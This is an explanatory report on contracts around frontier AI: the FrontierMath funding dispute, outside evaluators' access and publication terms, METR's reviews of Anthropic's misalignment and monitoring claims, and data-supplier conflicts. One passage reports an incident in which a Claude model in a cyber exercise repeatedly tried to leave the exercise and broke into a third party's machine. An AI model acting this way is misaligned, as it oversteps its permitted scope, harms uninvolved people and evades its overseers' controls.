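Epoch AI's *Clarifying the Creation and Use of the FrontierMath Benchmark* gives the main terms. OpenAI owned the 300 problems and had the solutions, except for a planned holdout set of 50. A holdout set is a set of questions or answers withheld from a developer so that others can check its scores. OpenAI would also own these 50 problems and receive the questions, but not the solutions. Epoch could test any company's model and publish the scores, but needed OpenAI's written permission to share the questions and answers with anyone else.

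Epoch also needed permission to publicly disclose OpenAI's role. It asked before the November announcement but got an answer only in time for the o3 announcement, about six weeks later.

Epoch's explanation of the secrecy changed over time. According to Meyer (2025), in *‘Manipulative and disgraceful’: OpenAI’s critics seize on math benchmarking scandal*, Epoch's associate director, Tamay Besiroglu, first said that the contract had prevented Epoch from disclosing the funding earlier. Epoch then clarified that the agreement had never stopped it from telling contributors that an AI company was the sponsor. In June, Epoch AI's *What is Epoch?* (2025) added that Epoch had disclosed the OpenAI relationship only to contributors who explicitly asked. The first two accounts are compatible, because Epoch could have mentioned "an AI company" in private without naming OpenAI in public. But the clarification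 shifts much of the blame from OpenAI's contract to Epoch.

The omission mattered to at least some of the mathematicians. TechCrunch's *AI benchmarking organization criticized for waiting to disclose funding from OpenAI* (2025) quotes Carina Hong, a Stanford doctoral student, who said six significant contributors had confirmed to her that they didn't know OpenAI would have exclusive access, and that most weren't sure they would have taken part had they known. Six people who spoke to a critic aren't a representative sample, but their doubts are reasonable. Someone might be glad to write a hard public test and still not want to give one lab a private tool for developing its models.

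### The promise not to train

Besiroglu said Epoch had a verbal agreement that OpenAI would not use the problems for training. When Meyer's article appeared, OpenAI had not told *Fortune* whether it had used its access in training o3. Nat McAleese, an OpenAI researcher, said publicly that the company had not used FrontierMath data to guide the development of o3 or its predecessor, o1. His statement covers more than the verbal agreement, which applied only to training, but it doesn't bind OpenAI for later models.

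A lab can use a benchmark to guide training without training on its problems. *Some lessons from the OpenAI FrontierMath debacle* points out that a lab could keep its promise and still use the problems to validate a process reward model, which grades the steps in another model's reasoning. It could also try twenty training methods and keep the one with the best FrontierMath score. The lab would then have an advantage over competitors that couldn't run the same test every day.

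OpenAI had legitimate reasons to want its own copy of the problems, which it could use to test unreleased models without showing them to outsiders. It also had little to gain from spoiling a test it had paid for. Epoch's lead mathematician, Elliot Glazer, believed the o3 score was accurate but said Epoch couldn't vouch for it before testing the model on the holdout set, which was still in development.

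Crouse (2025), in *OpenAI's o3*, reports that the version of o3 OpenAI released scored about 10% when Epoch tested it in April 2025. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v1, old)* suggests that OpenAI may have scored higher because it used more computing power, better supporting software, or a different set of problems (180, against Epoch's 290), so the drop doesn't show that OpenAI cheated. A benchmark contract should therefore require anyone who publishes a score to publish the test conditions too.

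### What a holdout set can show

If a model has memorised solutions, it should do worse on problems whose solutions its developer never had. But a small holdout gives an imprecise score. For a model that solves a fraction *p* of *n* problems, the standard error, a measure of how much the score would vary by chance, is √(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n*).

If a model solves 13 of 50 problems, or 26%, the standard error is √(0.26 × 0.74/50), or about 6 percentage points. The usual 95% range extends roughly two standard errors either way, so the model's true success rate on similar problems could be anywhere from about 14% to 38%. A test this size can expose a model that scores 26% on memorised problems but can really solve only 2%, since it would probably get one or two of the 50 right, though it can't reliably show that a lab has inflated its model's score from 20% to 26%.

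Epoch AI has since published FrontierMath results for several OpenAI models. Tiers 1–3 contain the original problems, and Tier 4 contains research-level problems added later. The figures come from Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4*, *New record on FrontierMath Tier 4* and *GPT-5.4 set a new record on FrontierMath*.

| Model and problems | Solved where OpenAI has the solutions | Solved where Epoch withholds them |
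|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 Pro, Tier 4, two runs combined | 3 of 28 | 5 of 20 |
| GPT-5.2 Pro, Tier 4 | 5 of 28 | 10 of 20 |
| GPT-5.4 Pro, Tier 4 | 25% of 28 | 55% of 20 |
| GPT-5.4 Pro, Tiers 1–3 | 52% of 237 | 42% of 53 |

On Tiers 1–3, GPT-5.4 Pro scored 10 points higher on problems for which OpenAI had the solutions. The standard error of that difference is about 7.5 points, so the real advantage could be as large as 25 points, or there could be none. Epoch correctly calls the difference statistically insignificant, but that doesn't rule out an advantage big enough to matter in a product announcement.

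On Tier 4, all three models did better on the withheld problems, the opposite of what memorisation would produce. Epoch found no evidence in GPT-5.2 Pro's results of over-fitting, meaning performance that depends on familiar examples. But if that model's 15 successes had fallen at random among the 48 problems, a split this uneven would occur only about 3% of the time. The withheld problems may be easier, which could hide an advantage on the others.

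A competitor's model would be a useful control. If a Google model, whose developer has none of the solutions, solves 20% of the first group and 50% of the second, the second group is probably easier. If an OpenAI model then solves 40% of the first group and also 50% of the second, its 20-point lead on only the first group would need an explanation.

The Tiers 1–3 holdout has another weakness. OpenAI has the questions for all 290 unpublished problems, so it could pay mathematicians to solve the 53 whose solutions it lacks. For Tier 4, Epoch withholds both the questions and the solutions to 20 problems. But Epoch has to send the questions to OpenAI's servers to test an OpenAI model, and it ran GPT-5.2 Pro by hand on the ChatGPT website. After that, the questions stay secret only if OpenAI doesn't keep or search the logs, and the contract should require this.

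A holdout set does not protect against errors in the answer key. In May 2026, Epoch AI announced in *FrontierMath Tiers 1-4* that an AI-assisted review had flagged fatal errors in about a third of the problems. A corrected version followed in June. According to Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tiers 1-3 (v2)*, 135 problems were fixed and 12 removed, together 42% of the total. The old errors might help an investigator, because a model that reproduces an unusual wrong answer from the key has probably seen the key.

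By September 2026 the argument over small differences was much weaker for Tier 4. OpenAI's *GPT‑6 Astra* reports a score of 98%. If that score covers all 41 unpublished problems in the corrected set, the model missed one, so it must have solved nearly all the problems that Epoch had withheld.

### Terms for a commissioned benchmark

OpenAI's reviewers had a self-interested reason to want better terms in 2024. Epoch itself says that OpenAI's exclusive access reduced confidence in the company's FrontierMath scores. That hurt OpenAI even though the result may well have been honest. The table sets out terms that would have avoided most of the dispute.

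| Term | FrontierMath in 2024 | What to agree before work starts |
|---|---|---|
| Funding disclosure | OpenAI's permission needed | Name the funder in the first public announcement |
| Data access | Not public until after the o3 announcement | Publish who has which questions and solutions |
| Limits on training | A verbal promise | Ban training, choosing between models, and writing similar problems from the set, all in writing |
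| Ownership | OpenAI | The tester owns the set and offers other labs equal access |
| Contributor consent | Only people who asked learned of OpenAI's role | Tell everyone the funder, the access and the permitted uses |
| Freedom to publish | Epoch could publish any model's scores | Keep this, and cover poor scores and later corrections |

The lab may resist the written limits most, because it wants a hard test largely to choose between models. As a compromise, the tester could keep the solutions and return only a total score, for a fixed number of runs a month. Violations of a written ban would still be hard to detect, since outsiders can't see a lab's training runs. The ban would at least give the tester a claim for breach, and an employee who saw the data misused could point to a specific broken rule.

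Epoch has adopted several of these terms. In 2025 it promised to tell all contributors about industry funding and data access before they take part, to keep ownership of future benchmarks, and to give AI companies equitable access. Its next mathematics benchmark, described in Epoch AI's *About FrontierMath*, launched in July 2026 and consists of unsolved problems, so there is no answer key to leak. Epoch owns the benchmark outright and sells any buyer access to the verifiers, which are programs that check proposed solutions, but OpenAI was the only buyer at launch.

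Epoch's published terms for testing xAI's Grok 4 in July 2025 are a good, short example of how to protect an evaluator's freedom to publish. xAI paid for the work and supplied computing credits. Epoch signed no non-disclosure agreement and publishes all results regardless of performance. It then reported that Grok 4 had solved one of 48 Tier 4 problems (2%), a result that a sponsor with a veto might have blocked. Epoch also disclosed that connection errors had affected eight of the other problems.

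### University and scientific partnerships

Research partners need the same terms, but publication is harder to settle. A company that funds a university project usually wants to read the paper before it is published, because it may need to remove confidential information or file a patent. Universities commonly accept a delay of 30 to 90 days for this, but they generally refuse to let the company block the findings. In the United States, a project can also lose its exemption from export controls if the company has a veto, because the exemption depends on the researchers' freedom to publish. The university might then need a licence before foreign students could work on the project.

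A contract that lets a funder delay disclosure should limit how long the delay can last. Epoch asked OpenAI for permission to name it as the funder and had to wait until OpenAI agreed. If the contract had treated silence as consent after 30 days, Epoch could have named OpenAI by early December, before the o3 announcement.

Dual-use findings justify a separate procedure. Suppose a biology partnership like those Anthropic runs finds that a model can help a novice grow a dangerous virus. Publishing the working steps could help an attacker, but hiding the result would leave other labs and governments unaware of the danger. The partners could publish the finding and share the steps only with people who have a legitimate reason to see them. The lab shouldn't decide alone what to withhold, because it could call an embarrassing result dangerous. A sensible clause would require whoever wants to withhold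 something to describe the specific harm in writing, and would let an outside biosecurity expert decide within a fixed time.

If the research involves people, the reviewer should compare the consent form with the partnership agreement's data clause. Suppose a university tests whether a lab's chatbot helps anxious students. The students may agree to let researchers read their conversations without agreeing to let the lab train on them. The form should name the lab and describe each use separately. It should also warn students that deleting a transcript won't undo any training already done on it.

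An ethics board can check all this, but the law may not require a privately funded study to use one. US federal rules on research with people apply mainly to federally funded studies and to work on regulated medical products. The contract should therefore require ethics review and bar the lab from receiving identifiable data until the board approves the transfer.

Researchers' financial interests are easy to miss, because the institution signs the contract but an individual may own shares. Scientists funded by the US National Institutes of Health must tell their university about payments of more than $5,000 in a year from a company connected to their work, and about any equity in a private one. That rule may not cover a project funded only by an AI lab, but the contract can include the same requirement. The contract should also require researchers to disclose free computing credits, which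 can be worth more than a consulting fee.

Organisations also have financial interests. According to Epoch AI's *Funders* page, Epoch invests part of its own funds in a diversified portfolio that includes semiconductor and AI stocks. The page lists OpenAI, Google DeepMind and xAI among Epoch's clients, and includes a 2026 audit of FrontierMath's data as work for OpenAI. Epoch gives amounts for most of its larger donations, including $22.7 million from the philanthropic funder Coefficient Giving in October 2026, but not for its work for companies. Readers therefore cannot tell how much income Epoch would lose if OpenAI stopped being a client.

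## Agreements to let governments and outside evaluators test models, 2024 to 2026

Testing agreements give governments and outside evaluators confidential information and, often, a model the public can't use yet. The lab has to trust them with both. The testers look for dangerous abilities, such as helping a novice make a biological weapon. If they find one, the lab may have to delay the release or add safeguards, whereas a poor score on a mathematics benchmark mostly hurts its reputation. The public usually can't check the results of these tests, so it has to trust them.

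### The US and British agreements

In August 2024 OpenAI and Anthropic agreed to let the US government body now called the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) test their models. That December, the US body and its British counterpart, now called the AI Security Institute, published the results of a joint test of OpenAI's o1 model. According to MeriTalk, CAISI has since renegotiated the two 2024 agreements to reflect the Trump administration's priorities. On 5 May 2026 CAISI signed agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI. By then it had completed more than 40 evaluations, though that total doesn't show how many led a lab to change or delay a model.

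The 2026 agreements cover tests before and after release, and research on AI security. Labs may also provide models with reduced or removed safeguards, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Center for AI Standards and Innovation signed frontier AI national security testing*. If a tester asks an ordinary model how to make a nerve agent and it refuses, the tester learns that the refusal training worked, but not what the model could have explained. Someone who later got around the refusals would get that explanation. Testers can measure this ability with a version that doesn't refuse, but criminals would also most want to steal that version.

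The full contracts are not public. Outsiders know who signed, when and for what general purpose, but not how much time CAISI gets, whether it may publish a bad result, or whether a lab must wait for the result before release. The word "may" in the summary suggests that labs can choose whether to hand over a model without safeguards, but the contracts could be stricter.

Even less is public about the British institute's terms, though some of its access is known. *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) reports that the institute had less than a week to evaluate Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5. OpenAI and Anthropic have also given the British and American institutes several versions of the classifiers that block dangerous requests, along with details of their design, known weaknesses and scores. Testers can use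 these to target a safeguard's weak points instead of guessing where they are.

Government testers don't depend on a lab's fees, but they have interests of their own. Their governments also buy AI models, and a new administration can change what the testers look for.

### How much access a tester needs

Charnock and colleagues divide access into what the tester can do with the model, what the lab tells the tester about it, and how long the tester has. Most outside testers get "black-box" access, which lets them send the model requests and read its answers, and sometimes its written reasoning. "Grey-box" access also gives the tester a limited view of the model's internal workings and lets them train it further on their own data. With "white-box" access, the tester can inspect and alter the internal workings freely.

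The level of access matters most for rare behaviour. Suppose a model gives a particular dangerous answer once in 10,000 attempts. A tester who asks 10,000 times has about a 63% chance of seeing it, and would need roughly 30,000 attempts for a 95% chance. A tester with grey-box access can read the probability the model gives to each successive word and calculate the chance of that answer directly, but only if the tester already has the answer in mind. Training the model further partly makes up for this limitation, because it can bring out abilities that ordinary questions don't reveal.

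Charnock and colleagues combine the three parts into three access levels.

| | Access Level 1 | Access Level 2 | Access Level 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Use of the model | Black-box, including versions without refusals or filters | Adds further training, word probabilities and the filters' responses | Adds full access to internal workings and filters |
| Information from the lab | Risky topics in the training data, the model's standing instructions, how well safeguards perform | Adds detailed test methods and tool settings | Adds the make-up of the datasets, full internal test reports and filter thresholds |
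| Time | At least 20 working days | At least 20 working days | More than 20 working days |
| Suited to | Minor updates and low-risk models | Models with a significant jump in ability | Models whose release depends on the result |

The levels are meant to define "appropriate" access, which the EU's code of practice for general-purpose models asks for but doesn't define. The code does say that 20 working days is appropriate for most evaluations. Testers of Claude Sonnet 4 and Sonnet 4.5 had about a week, so those tests were too short to meet even the first level. In a week, a tester can run existing tests and find obvious problems, but usually can't build a new test or repeat one that failed. Longer tests cause delay, and the lab may keep changing the model while they run, so the contract should require the lab to say how the released version differs from the one tested.

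Labs sometimes give evaluators very little information. For one evaluation, OpenAI told METR, a non-profit evaluator, that METR's findings didn't contradict OpenAI's own results. That kind of assurance takes a lab almost no effort and may help the evaluator notice a badly run test, but the evaluator can't verify it.

Deeper access also gives a dishonest or careless tester more to leak. Word probabilities can reveal a model's size and design, and white-box access could let someone reconstruct parts of the weights. A list of requests that got past the filters would help any attacker. A tester who works for several labs may also unintentionally carry know-how from one to another.

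Charnock and colleagues think labs can manage most of these risks with methods from other industries. A lab can keep the weights on its own servers and let testers work through a controlled connection or in its offices. It can issue accounts that expire, limit each person to the files they need, log what they open, and use confidentiality agreements for the rest. They conclude that labs can already offer Level 2, while outsiders had not yet tried white-box testing on a closed model.

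The argument is convincing for theft of the weights, since a tester who never holds a copy can't lose one. It is weaker for knowledge of how a lab trains its models, which a tester keeps after the contract ends and the account expires.

### Testers as a security risk

METR (Model Evaluation and Threat Research) studies whether AI developers are on track to lose control of their systems. It handles confidential information from several competing labs and has published an outline of how it does so, which includes sorting the information into six levels (METR, 2026). Only the researchers who work on an unreleased model may see its outputs, and they refer to it by an animal codename, even when both people know which model they mean. Staff training includes mock questioning and teaches that denying having access to one model can reveal access to another, and that betting on a public prediction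 market can leak inside knowledge.

METR also tells staff to base any comment about a lab on public information. This protects the labs, but it makes the terms for official reports very important, because those reports are the only place where the people who know most about a lab's safety can publicly share what they learned in private.

METR (2026), an outside evaluator, disclosed two security incidents from that year. In March, thieves stole a key for using public models and ran up a large bill in credits. In May, attackers probed METR's systems and tried to reach internal data through a connection that METR had exposed by mistake. METR believes the attackers got nothing sensitive, and it increased its spending on security. A lab's reviewer should check a tester's security as carefully as a cloud partner's, and require the tester to report near-misses as well as successful thefts.

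A test can harm people outside the agreement too. SC Media's *Anthropic finds 4th real-world attack by Claude agent, details models’ ‘biased reasoning’* describes four incidents in which Claude models attacked real organisations during cybersecurity exercises built by an outside company, Irregular. The models were told they had no internet access, but a configuration error gave it to them. In January 2026 an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 accidentally disabled its intended target and tried eight times to leave the exercise. It then broke into a third party's machine, apparently mistaking it for part of the test, and viewed one person's private information.

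Anthropic notified the victim and signed an agreement for METR to investigate all four incidents. A contract for this kind of test should specify who confirms that the exercise is cut off from the internet, who monitors it, and who informs anyone it harms.

### What an audit can promise

Access levels describe what a tester receives. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) proposes four AI Assurance Levels (AALs) to describe how much confidence readers can have in the results.

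At AAL-1, which Brundage and colleagues call the peak of current practice, auditors rely heavily on what the company tells them and can draw conclusions mainly about a particular system. AAL-2 requires auditors to use more non-public information, rely less on the company's statements, and examine the whole company, including how it makes safety decisions and uses models internally. At AAL-3, auditors assume still less. At AAL-4, they could rule out that the company had deceived them about anything important. Brundage and colleagues recommend AAL-1 for advanced models generally and AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the leading companies. They say AAL-3 and AAL-4 are not yet feasible.

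Suppose a lab says it monitors all internal use of its strongest model. At the lowest level, an auditor might read the monitoring policy and check that it fits the lab's other documents. An AAL-2 auditor could examine logs and interview the staff who respond to alerts. To reach AAL-4, the auditor would have to show that no unlogged copy of the model was running elsewhere, which is much harder than checking the logs the lab provides.

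Brundage and colleagues want auditors to disclose financial ties and to observe cooling-off periods when people move between labs and auditing firms. Standard terms would stop labs from shopping for a lenient auditor. They also want alternatives to the usual arrangement, in which the company pays for its own audit. Several of the authors work for organisations that do these assessments, including METR, so they have an interest in labs buying more of them. The proposals are still good, and some would cost those organisations money.

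METR is partly independent of the AI companies whose models it tests. It takes no funding from them and refuses donations from employees of the leading ones, although it uses large amounts of free model access. The UK AI Security Institute is among its funders. METR still needs the labs' permission to test their models, and a lab that dislikes one review can decline the next.

### METR's October 2026 review of Anthropic

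Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) has a chapter on misalignment, the possibility that its models might pursue harmful goals of their own. Anthropic makes eight claims there, including that the models probably don't have strong abilities to do harm undetected, that severe hidden misalignment is very unlikely, and that safeguards such as monitoring would probably stop most of the harms it considers.

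Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) assessed those arguments for METR in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. They relied only on Anthropic's internal version of the report, and they describe their review as relatively lightweight. Anthropic had the right to redact any part of the review or veto it, and made no redactions. METR made small changes after hearing Anthropic's comments but didn't change its conclusions.

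The reviewers' best guess was that Anthropic was right about the risk being low as of July 2026. They based this mainly on the models' limited abilities, and less on the safeguards and the training meant to make models behave well. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and weren't confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk.

The reason the risk is low affects whether it will stay low as models improve. If good monitoring keeps the risk low, the same monitoring may help with the next model. But if the risk is low because the current model isn't capable enough to cause a catastrophe, that protection weakens with each more capable model, and labs are working hard to build such models.

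METR also saw examples that Anthropic had removed from the public version, and these examples led the reviewers to think Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested. It is useful for readers to know that the missing examples count against the monitoring, but they can't judge how serious the examples are. On Brundage and colleagues' proposed scale, this review probably reaches AAL-1 at most, because all the evidence came from a document the company had written about itself.

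A lab's veto over publication makes a review less reassuring even when the lab doesn't use it. If a lab blocked a critical review, the public might never find out, so readers can't be sure that the published reviews are typical. Jurkovic and colleagues helped by disclosing the veto, and said they expected future work to have different terms.

METR's access did not grow steadily over time. For METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025), Anthropic provided the redacted and unredacted drafts, answered written questions and made staff available for interviews. In March 2026, METR reviewed a later report and saw five passages missing from the public version (METR, 2026). Any such agreement should at least give the reviewer both versions, so that the reviewer can tell whether the cuts make the public one misleading.

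### More access, more redactions

In November METR published a much deeper study of how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's own research. Its researchers interviewed staff and saw internal data, including scores for unreleased models. They found that Anthropic was developing AI about twice as fast as a year earlier, according to ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). In a companion piece, *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that catastrophic risk from the July models was low, but thought it plausible that those models had already crossed the early warning threshold for automated research.

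This time Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, according to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR could publish its main conclusions about risk, disclose that material had been redacted and state whether its findings depended on that material. It added a table of the important evidence it could and couldn't discuss. METR's conclusions rested on better evidence than in the October review, but readers could check less of it.

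Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, defended the redactions in a statement that ETV Bharat reproduces. He accepted that they made METR's work harder to check. But he wrote that details of what was driving the acceleration were commercially sensitive and could show other developers how to go faster, which would worsen the risks METR was worried about.

The safety half of this argument is reasonable, but it supports the same redactions as Anthropic's commercial interest, so an outsider can't tell which one led to a particular redaction. METR's staff can judge that better, which is a good reason to let them say publicly when they think a redaction goes too far.

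Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR but was writing in a personal capacity, argues for openness in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* (2026). She points out that researchers have not settled on methods for measuring whether a model might try to escape human control. Financial auditors can publish a short opinion because accountants broadly agree on how to check the figures. In AI safety, two competent reviewers may read the same evidence differently, and researchers can't develop shared standards from private judgements. Her argument seems strongest for evidence about how a model behaves and how well safeguards work. It is weaker for training methods, which a competitor could copy, and for experiments that would teach someone to make a weapon.

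### Terms that serve both sides

Labs and testers were negotiating over this in the autumn of 2026. Reuters reported that Anthropic and OpenAI had sought significant control over what reviewers could publish, for fear of leaking trade secrets. Anthropic then became more open in the talks, according to NDTV's *Anthropic Grants Outside Evaluator METR Employee-Level Access In AI Safety Push*, which carries a later Reuters story. On 15 October Anthropic announced three tiers for outside evaluators:

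- In the lowest tier, evaluators investigate a narrow question and need Anthropic's approval to publish.
- The middle tier gives them more information. They can publish without approval, subject to redactions that they may challenge in public.
- Evaluators in the highest tier work much like employees, with similar publication rights to the middle tier.

METR is in the highest tier. Six of its staff have Anthropic computers, office space and roughly the same access to internal systems as Anthropic's risk assessors. Anthropic can't veto their findings. CNA's *Anthropic grants AI evaluator METR employee-level access to its models* lists customer data, legally privileged information and certain details of model architecture among the permitted redactions. The October and November reviews began under earlier arrangements, so they don't show how these terms work in practice.

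The new arrangement doesn't fit neatly into the three access levels. METR can learn far more about Anthropic's practices than most testers can, but it still has no access to the models' architecture, which Charnock and colleagues treat as sensitive information that even grey-box access might reveal. This limit matters little for checking whether staff follow the monitoring policy, but it could matter more to a tester looking for hidden behaviour inside the model.

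SecureBio, a biosecurity non-profit, is in the lowest tier and is reviewing the report's chapter on chemical and biological weapons. Secrecy is easiest to justify on this subject, but Anthropic's right to approve publication is broader than the danger requires, because it would let Anthropic withhold an embarrassing conclusion that contains no hazardous detail. A narrower clause would let Anthropic remove instructions and experimental results that could help an attacker, while leaving SecureBio free to say whether it agrees with Anthropic's assessment.

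Several other terms would give evaluators more freedom while putting few of a lab's secrets at risk. The contract could give the lab a fixed period, perhaps 15 working days, to correct errors and request redactions, after which the evaluator may publish. Without a deadline, a lab can delay a report until the model is on sale. Each redaction should fall under a category named in the contract. METR's report on GPT-5 had a simple version of this. Lucas Sato, a staff member, listed what was missing, including longer extracts from the model's reasoning, and added that none of it affected the conclusions.

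METR has asked labs to allow private staff interviews, which help evaluators find problems that don't appear in documents. The contract should bar managers from attending and protect employees who speak candidly. Brundage and colleagues also suggest giving the full, unredacted report to the company's board and, in some cases, to a regulator. A board member could then ask why the public version left out a weakness, and an executive could no longer keep knowledge of it within the team that caused it.

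Anthropic and OpenAI still choose who reviews them. Standard terms reduce but don't remove the advantage of choosing a lenient evaluator, and a lab can still end an arrangement after a critical report. The contract could require the lab to give notice before doing so and let the evaluator announce that the work has stopped. If the two sides can't agree on a redaction, METR may object publicly without revealing what Anthropic removed. Readers would then know about the dispute but couldn't settle it. An outside expert who had signed a confidentiality agreement could read the passage and decide the dispute.

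## Companies that supply training data to several labs, 2025 to 2026

Like outside testers, companies that supply training data often work for several competing labs at once. Mercor, a San Francisco start-up, has worked for OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta. It recruits engineers, lawyers, doctors and other specialists, who write tasks for the labs' models and grade the answers. These contractors together receive 60–70% of what Mercor bills, or more than $4 million a day, according to Outlook Business' *AI Training Startup Mercor Aims to Double Valuation to $20 Bn*.

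If a lab wants its model to get better at checking leases, a lawyer might write a lease with a hidden unfair clause, a good answer, and a scoring guide that gives points for finding the clause. During training, the model tries the task many times, and the lab adjusts the weights to make high-scoring answers more likely. A few thousand such files would show a competitor the lab's priorities and its standards for a good answer. Files about which requests to refuse could also help someone get around the model's safeguards.

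### Meta's stake in Scale AI

Scale AI, founded in 2016, built its business on labelling text and images for clients that included Google, OpenAI and Meta. In June 2025 Meta invested $14.3 billion for a 49% stake and hired Scale's chief executive, Alexandr Wang, to work on "superintelligence" (Metz, *OpenAI is phasing out Scale AI work following startup's Meta deal*, 2025). The shares carried no votes, and the deal valued Scale at more than $29 billion (Axios, *Meta finalizes $15 billion deal for Scale AI stake*, 2025).

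Meta's lack of votes limited its formal control over Scale. But Wang presumably knew a good deal about what Scale's other clients were buying. Fortune (2025) reported that he would stay on Scale's board, which would make a Meta employee a director of a company that held confidential files from Meta's rivals.

Google, Scale's largest customer, had planned to pay it about $200 million in 2025. Reuters' *Exclusive-Google, Scale AI's largest customer, plans split after Meta deal, sources say* (2025) cites five unnamed people who said Google now planned to cut ties with Scale. Microsoft and xAI were reportedly looking to pull back too.

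OpenAI's reasons are less clear. Its finance chief, Sarah Friar, first signalled that OpenAI would keep working with Scale, but within days a spokesperson confirmed that OpenAI was phasing out the work. The spokesperson said the phase-out began before Meta's investment, because OpenAI needed more specialised data than Scale could provide. If so, OpenAI would have left even without a conflict of interest.

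To reassure its clients, Scale promised in *What Meta’s Investment Means for Our Customers, Partners, and Contributors* (Lennon and Levinson, 2025) that Meta would not get access to its internal systems or to customers' confidential information. Scale's interim chief executive, Jason Droege, said in Bloomberg's *Scale AI CEO Stresses Startup’s Independence After Meta Deal* (2025) that Meta had no "preferential access". A client could check these assurances only if its contract let it see who had opened its files.

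### Change of control and separate teams

A change-of-control clause lets a customer end its contract, or requires the customer's consent, when a supplier gets a new owner. Lawyers often define a change of control as the sale of more than half of the voting shares, and Meta's purchase of a 49% non-voting stake in Scale would not have met that definition. Scale's contracts are private, so outsiders don't know whether they included such a clause or how it defined control.

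A lab worried about competitors needs a broader trigger, which could cover a competitor buying more than 10% of the supplier, placing an employee on its board or hiring its chief executive. If any of these happens, the lab should get prompt notice, the right to stop work without a penalty, and the return or deletion of its files. A supplier will probably charge more for this, because it could lose customers under the clause while an investor is valuing the company.

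Even with a good contract clause, Wang would still have known what he had learned at Scale. California, where Scale has its headquarters, generally doesn't enforce agreements that stop people from joining a competitor. Scale's clients would have had to rely on Wang's duty of confidentiality, and a breach of that duty is hard to detect when someone simply remembers which methods worked.

Limiting what the supplier's executives learn in the first place is safer. Each client can have its own project managers, workspace and access keys, while executives see budgets and staffing but not the task files. This costs more because the supplier can't move people between projects or reuse work as easily.

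Contractors are harder to separate by lab. OpenAI's professional services rule against doing similar work for two labs at once would be expensive to apply to them. One lab might give a tax lawyer only a few hours of work a week, so a data supplier would have to pay some experts for idle time or lose them. A cheaper rule would let contractors work for two labs, but not on the same subject within, say, three months.

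### The breach at Mercor

*How Meta's Scale Deal Upended the AI Data Industry* (Perrigo, 2025) describes Meta's rivals moving work from Scale to other data companies. OpenAI was already relying more on Mercor, according to Metz's unnamed source. Moving to Mercor avoided a supplier that Meta partly owned, but it left several labs depending on the security of another shared supplier.

An intruder had access to some of Mercor's systems between 24 and 30 March 2026 and downloaded data, according to Mercor's *Notice of Data Breach* (2026). The intruder got in through compromised third-party software, and Mercor said it was one of thousands of companies affected.

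A group using the name Lapsus$ claimed to have up to four terabytes of Mercor's data. It published samples that appeared to include workplace messages, internal support tickets and two videos of contractors talking with Mercor's AI systems (Nolan, 2026, *Mercor, a $10 billion AI startup that works with companies including OpenAI*). The leak may also have revealed how labs choose data, what rules they give labellers and how they plan training, according to The Next Web's *Meta freezes AI data work after breach puts training secrets at risk* (2026). Press reports linked some of the leaked information to a later incident involving Anthropic's Mythos model.

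Meta paused its work with Mercor indefinitely. OpenAI investigated whether the breach had exposed its training data, but continued its projects and said its users' data was not involved, according to GRC Report's *Meta Hits Pause on Mercor as Breach Sends a Chill*. Anthropic declined to comment. Meta may have had more data at risk than OpenAI, or may have found it easier to do without Mercor.

On 25 June Mercor (2026) announced that it had completed its investigation. It said the effect on customers' information was "very limited", because many customers operate on their own platforms, and that it had given each customer the findings relevant to them. It had also audited its third-party software, begun to change access keys regularly and added round-the-clock monitoring.

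Mercor added that "all frontier labs" had increased their work with it. That is hard to reconcile with Meta's pause, unless Mercor doesn't count Meta as a frontier lab. Unlike other reports, Teiss' *AI recruitment startup Mercor says March data breach exposed client information* says that Meta had ended the relationship. OpenAI and Anthropic were still customers in July.

### The lawsuits

Contractors began suing Mercor on 1 April, and the company faced at least seven proposed class actions within about three weeks. The first complaints accused it of negligence, breach of privacy and failing to train its staff in security, according to HR Dive. A suit filed on 21 April alleges that the stolen data included recorded interviews, facial biometrics, background checks, bank details and screenshots from contractors' own computers, according to its lawyers in Hausfeld's *Mercor Data Breach*.

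One complaint puts the number of people exposed at more than 40,000, while Mercor refers to "a very limited subset" of its nearly five million experts. Both could be right, because 40,000 is less than 1% of five million. The files include contractors' Social Security numbers. Mercor emailed contractors about the incident in early April, but didn't send notices saying which of their data the intruder had taken until late June, almost three months after the breach. It offered them two years of free credit monitoring.

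Some of the allegations concern Mercor's ordinary business rather than the breach. *Workers sue $10 billion AI startup for collecting and exposing personal data* (Bindley, 2026) reports that plaintiffs accuse Mercor of sharing background checks with partners in violation of federal rules, using recorded job interviews to train AI, and training clients' models on material that other companies may own. Mercor called the claims speculative and said it "strongly" disputed them. It also said it complies with all relevant laws, according to a longer extract from its reply in PYMNTS's *AI Startup Mercor Faces Lawsuit Over Data Breach* (2026).

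The allegation about other companies' material should worry labs most. An expert hired to write realistic banking tasks might reuse a former employer's spreadsheet. The lab would then have trained on a trade secret without knowing it, and deleting the file later would not undo the training. Labs could face this problem with any supplier that pays experts to recreate their real work, whatever the courts decide about Mercor.

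### Mercor's other clients and investments

On 10 November 2026 Mercor announced that it had raised $750 million at a valuation of $20 billion, double its valuation a year earlier. The breach evidently did not deter investors, who included Nvidia and Salesforce. Both companies also develop AI, so a lab might reasonably ask what information about Mercor's business they receive as shareholders.

*Organizing human intelligence for the entire economy* (Foody, 2026) sets out the chief executive's plans to expand sales to ordinary businesses. Many of these businesses want to train an open model further for their own needs, which could reduce what they buy from the labs. Foody writes that labs and businesses draw on the same experts and evaluation methods, and adds, "What we learn on one side makes us better on the other."

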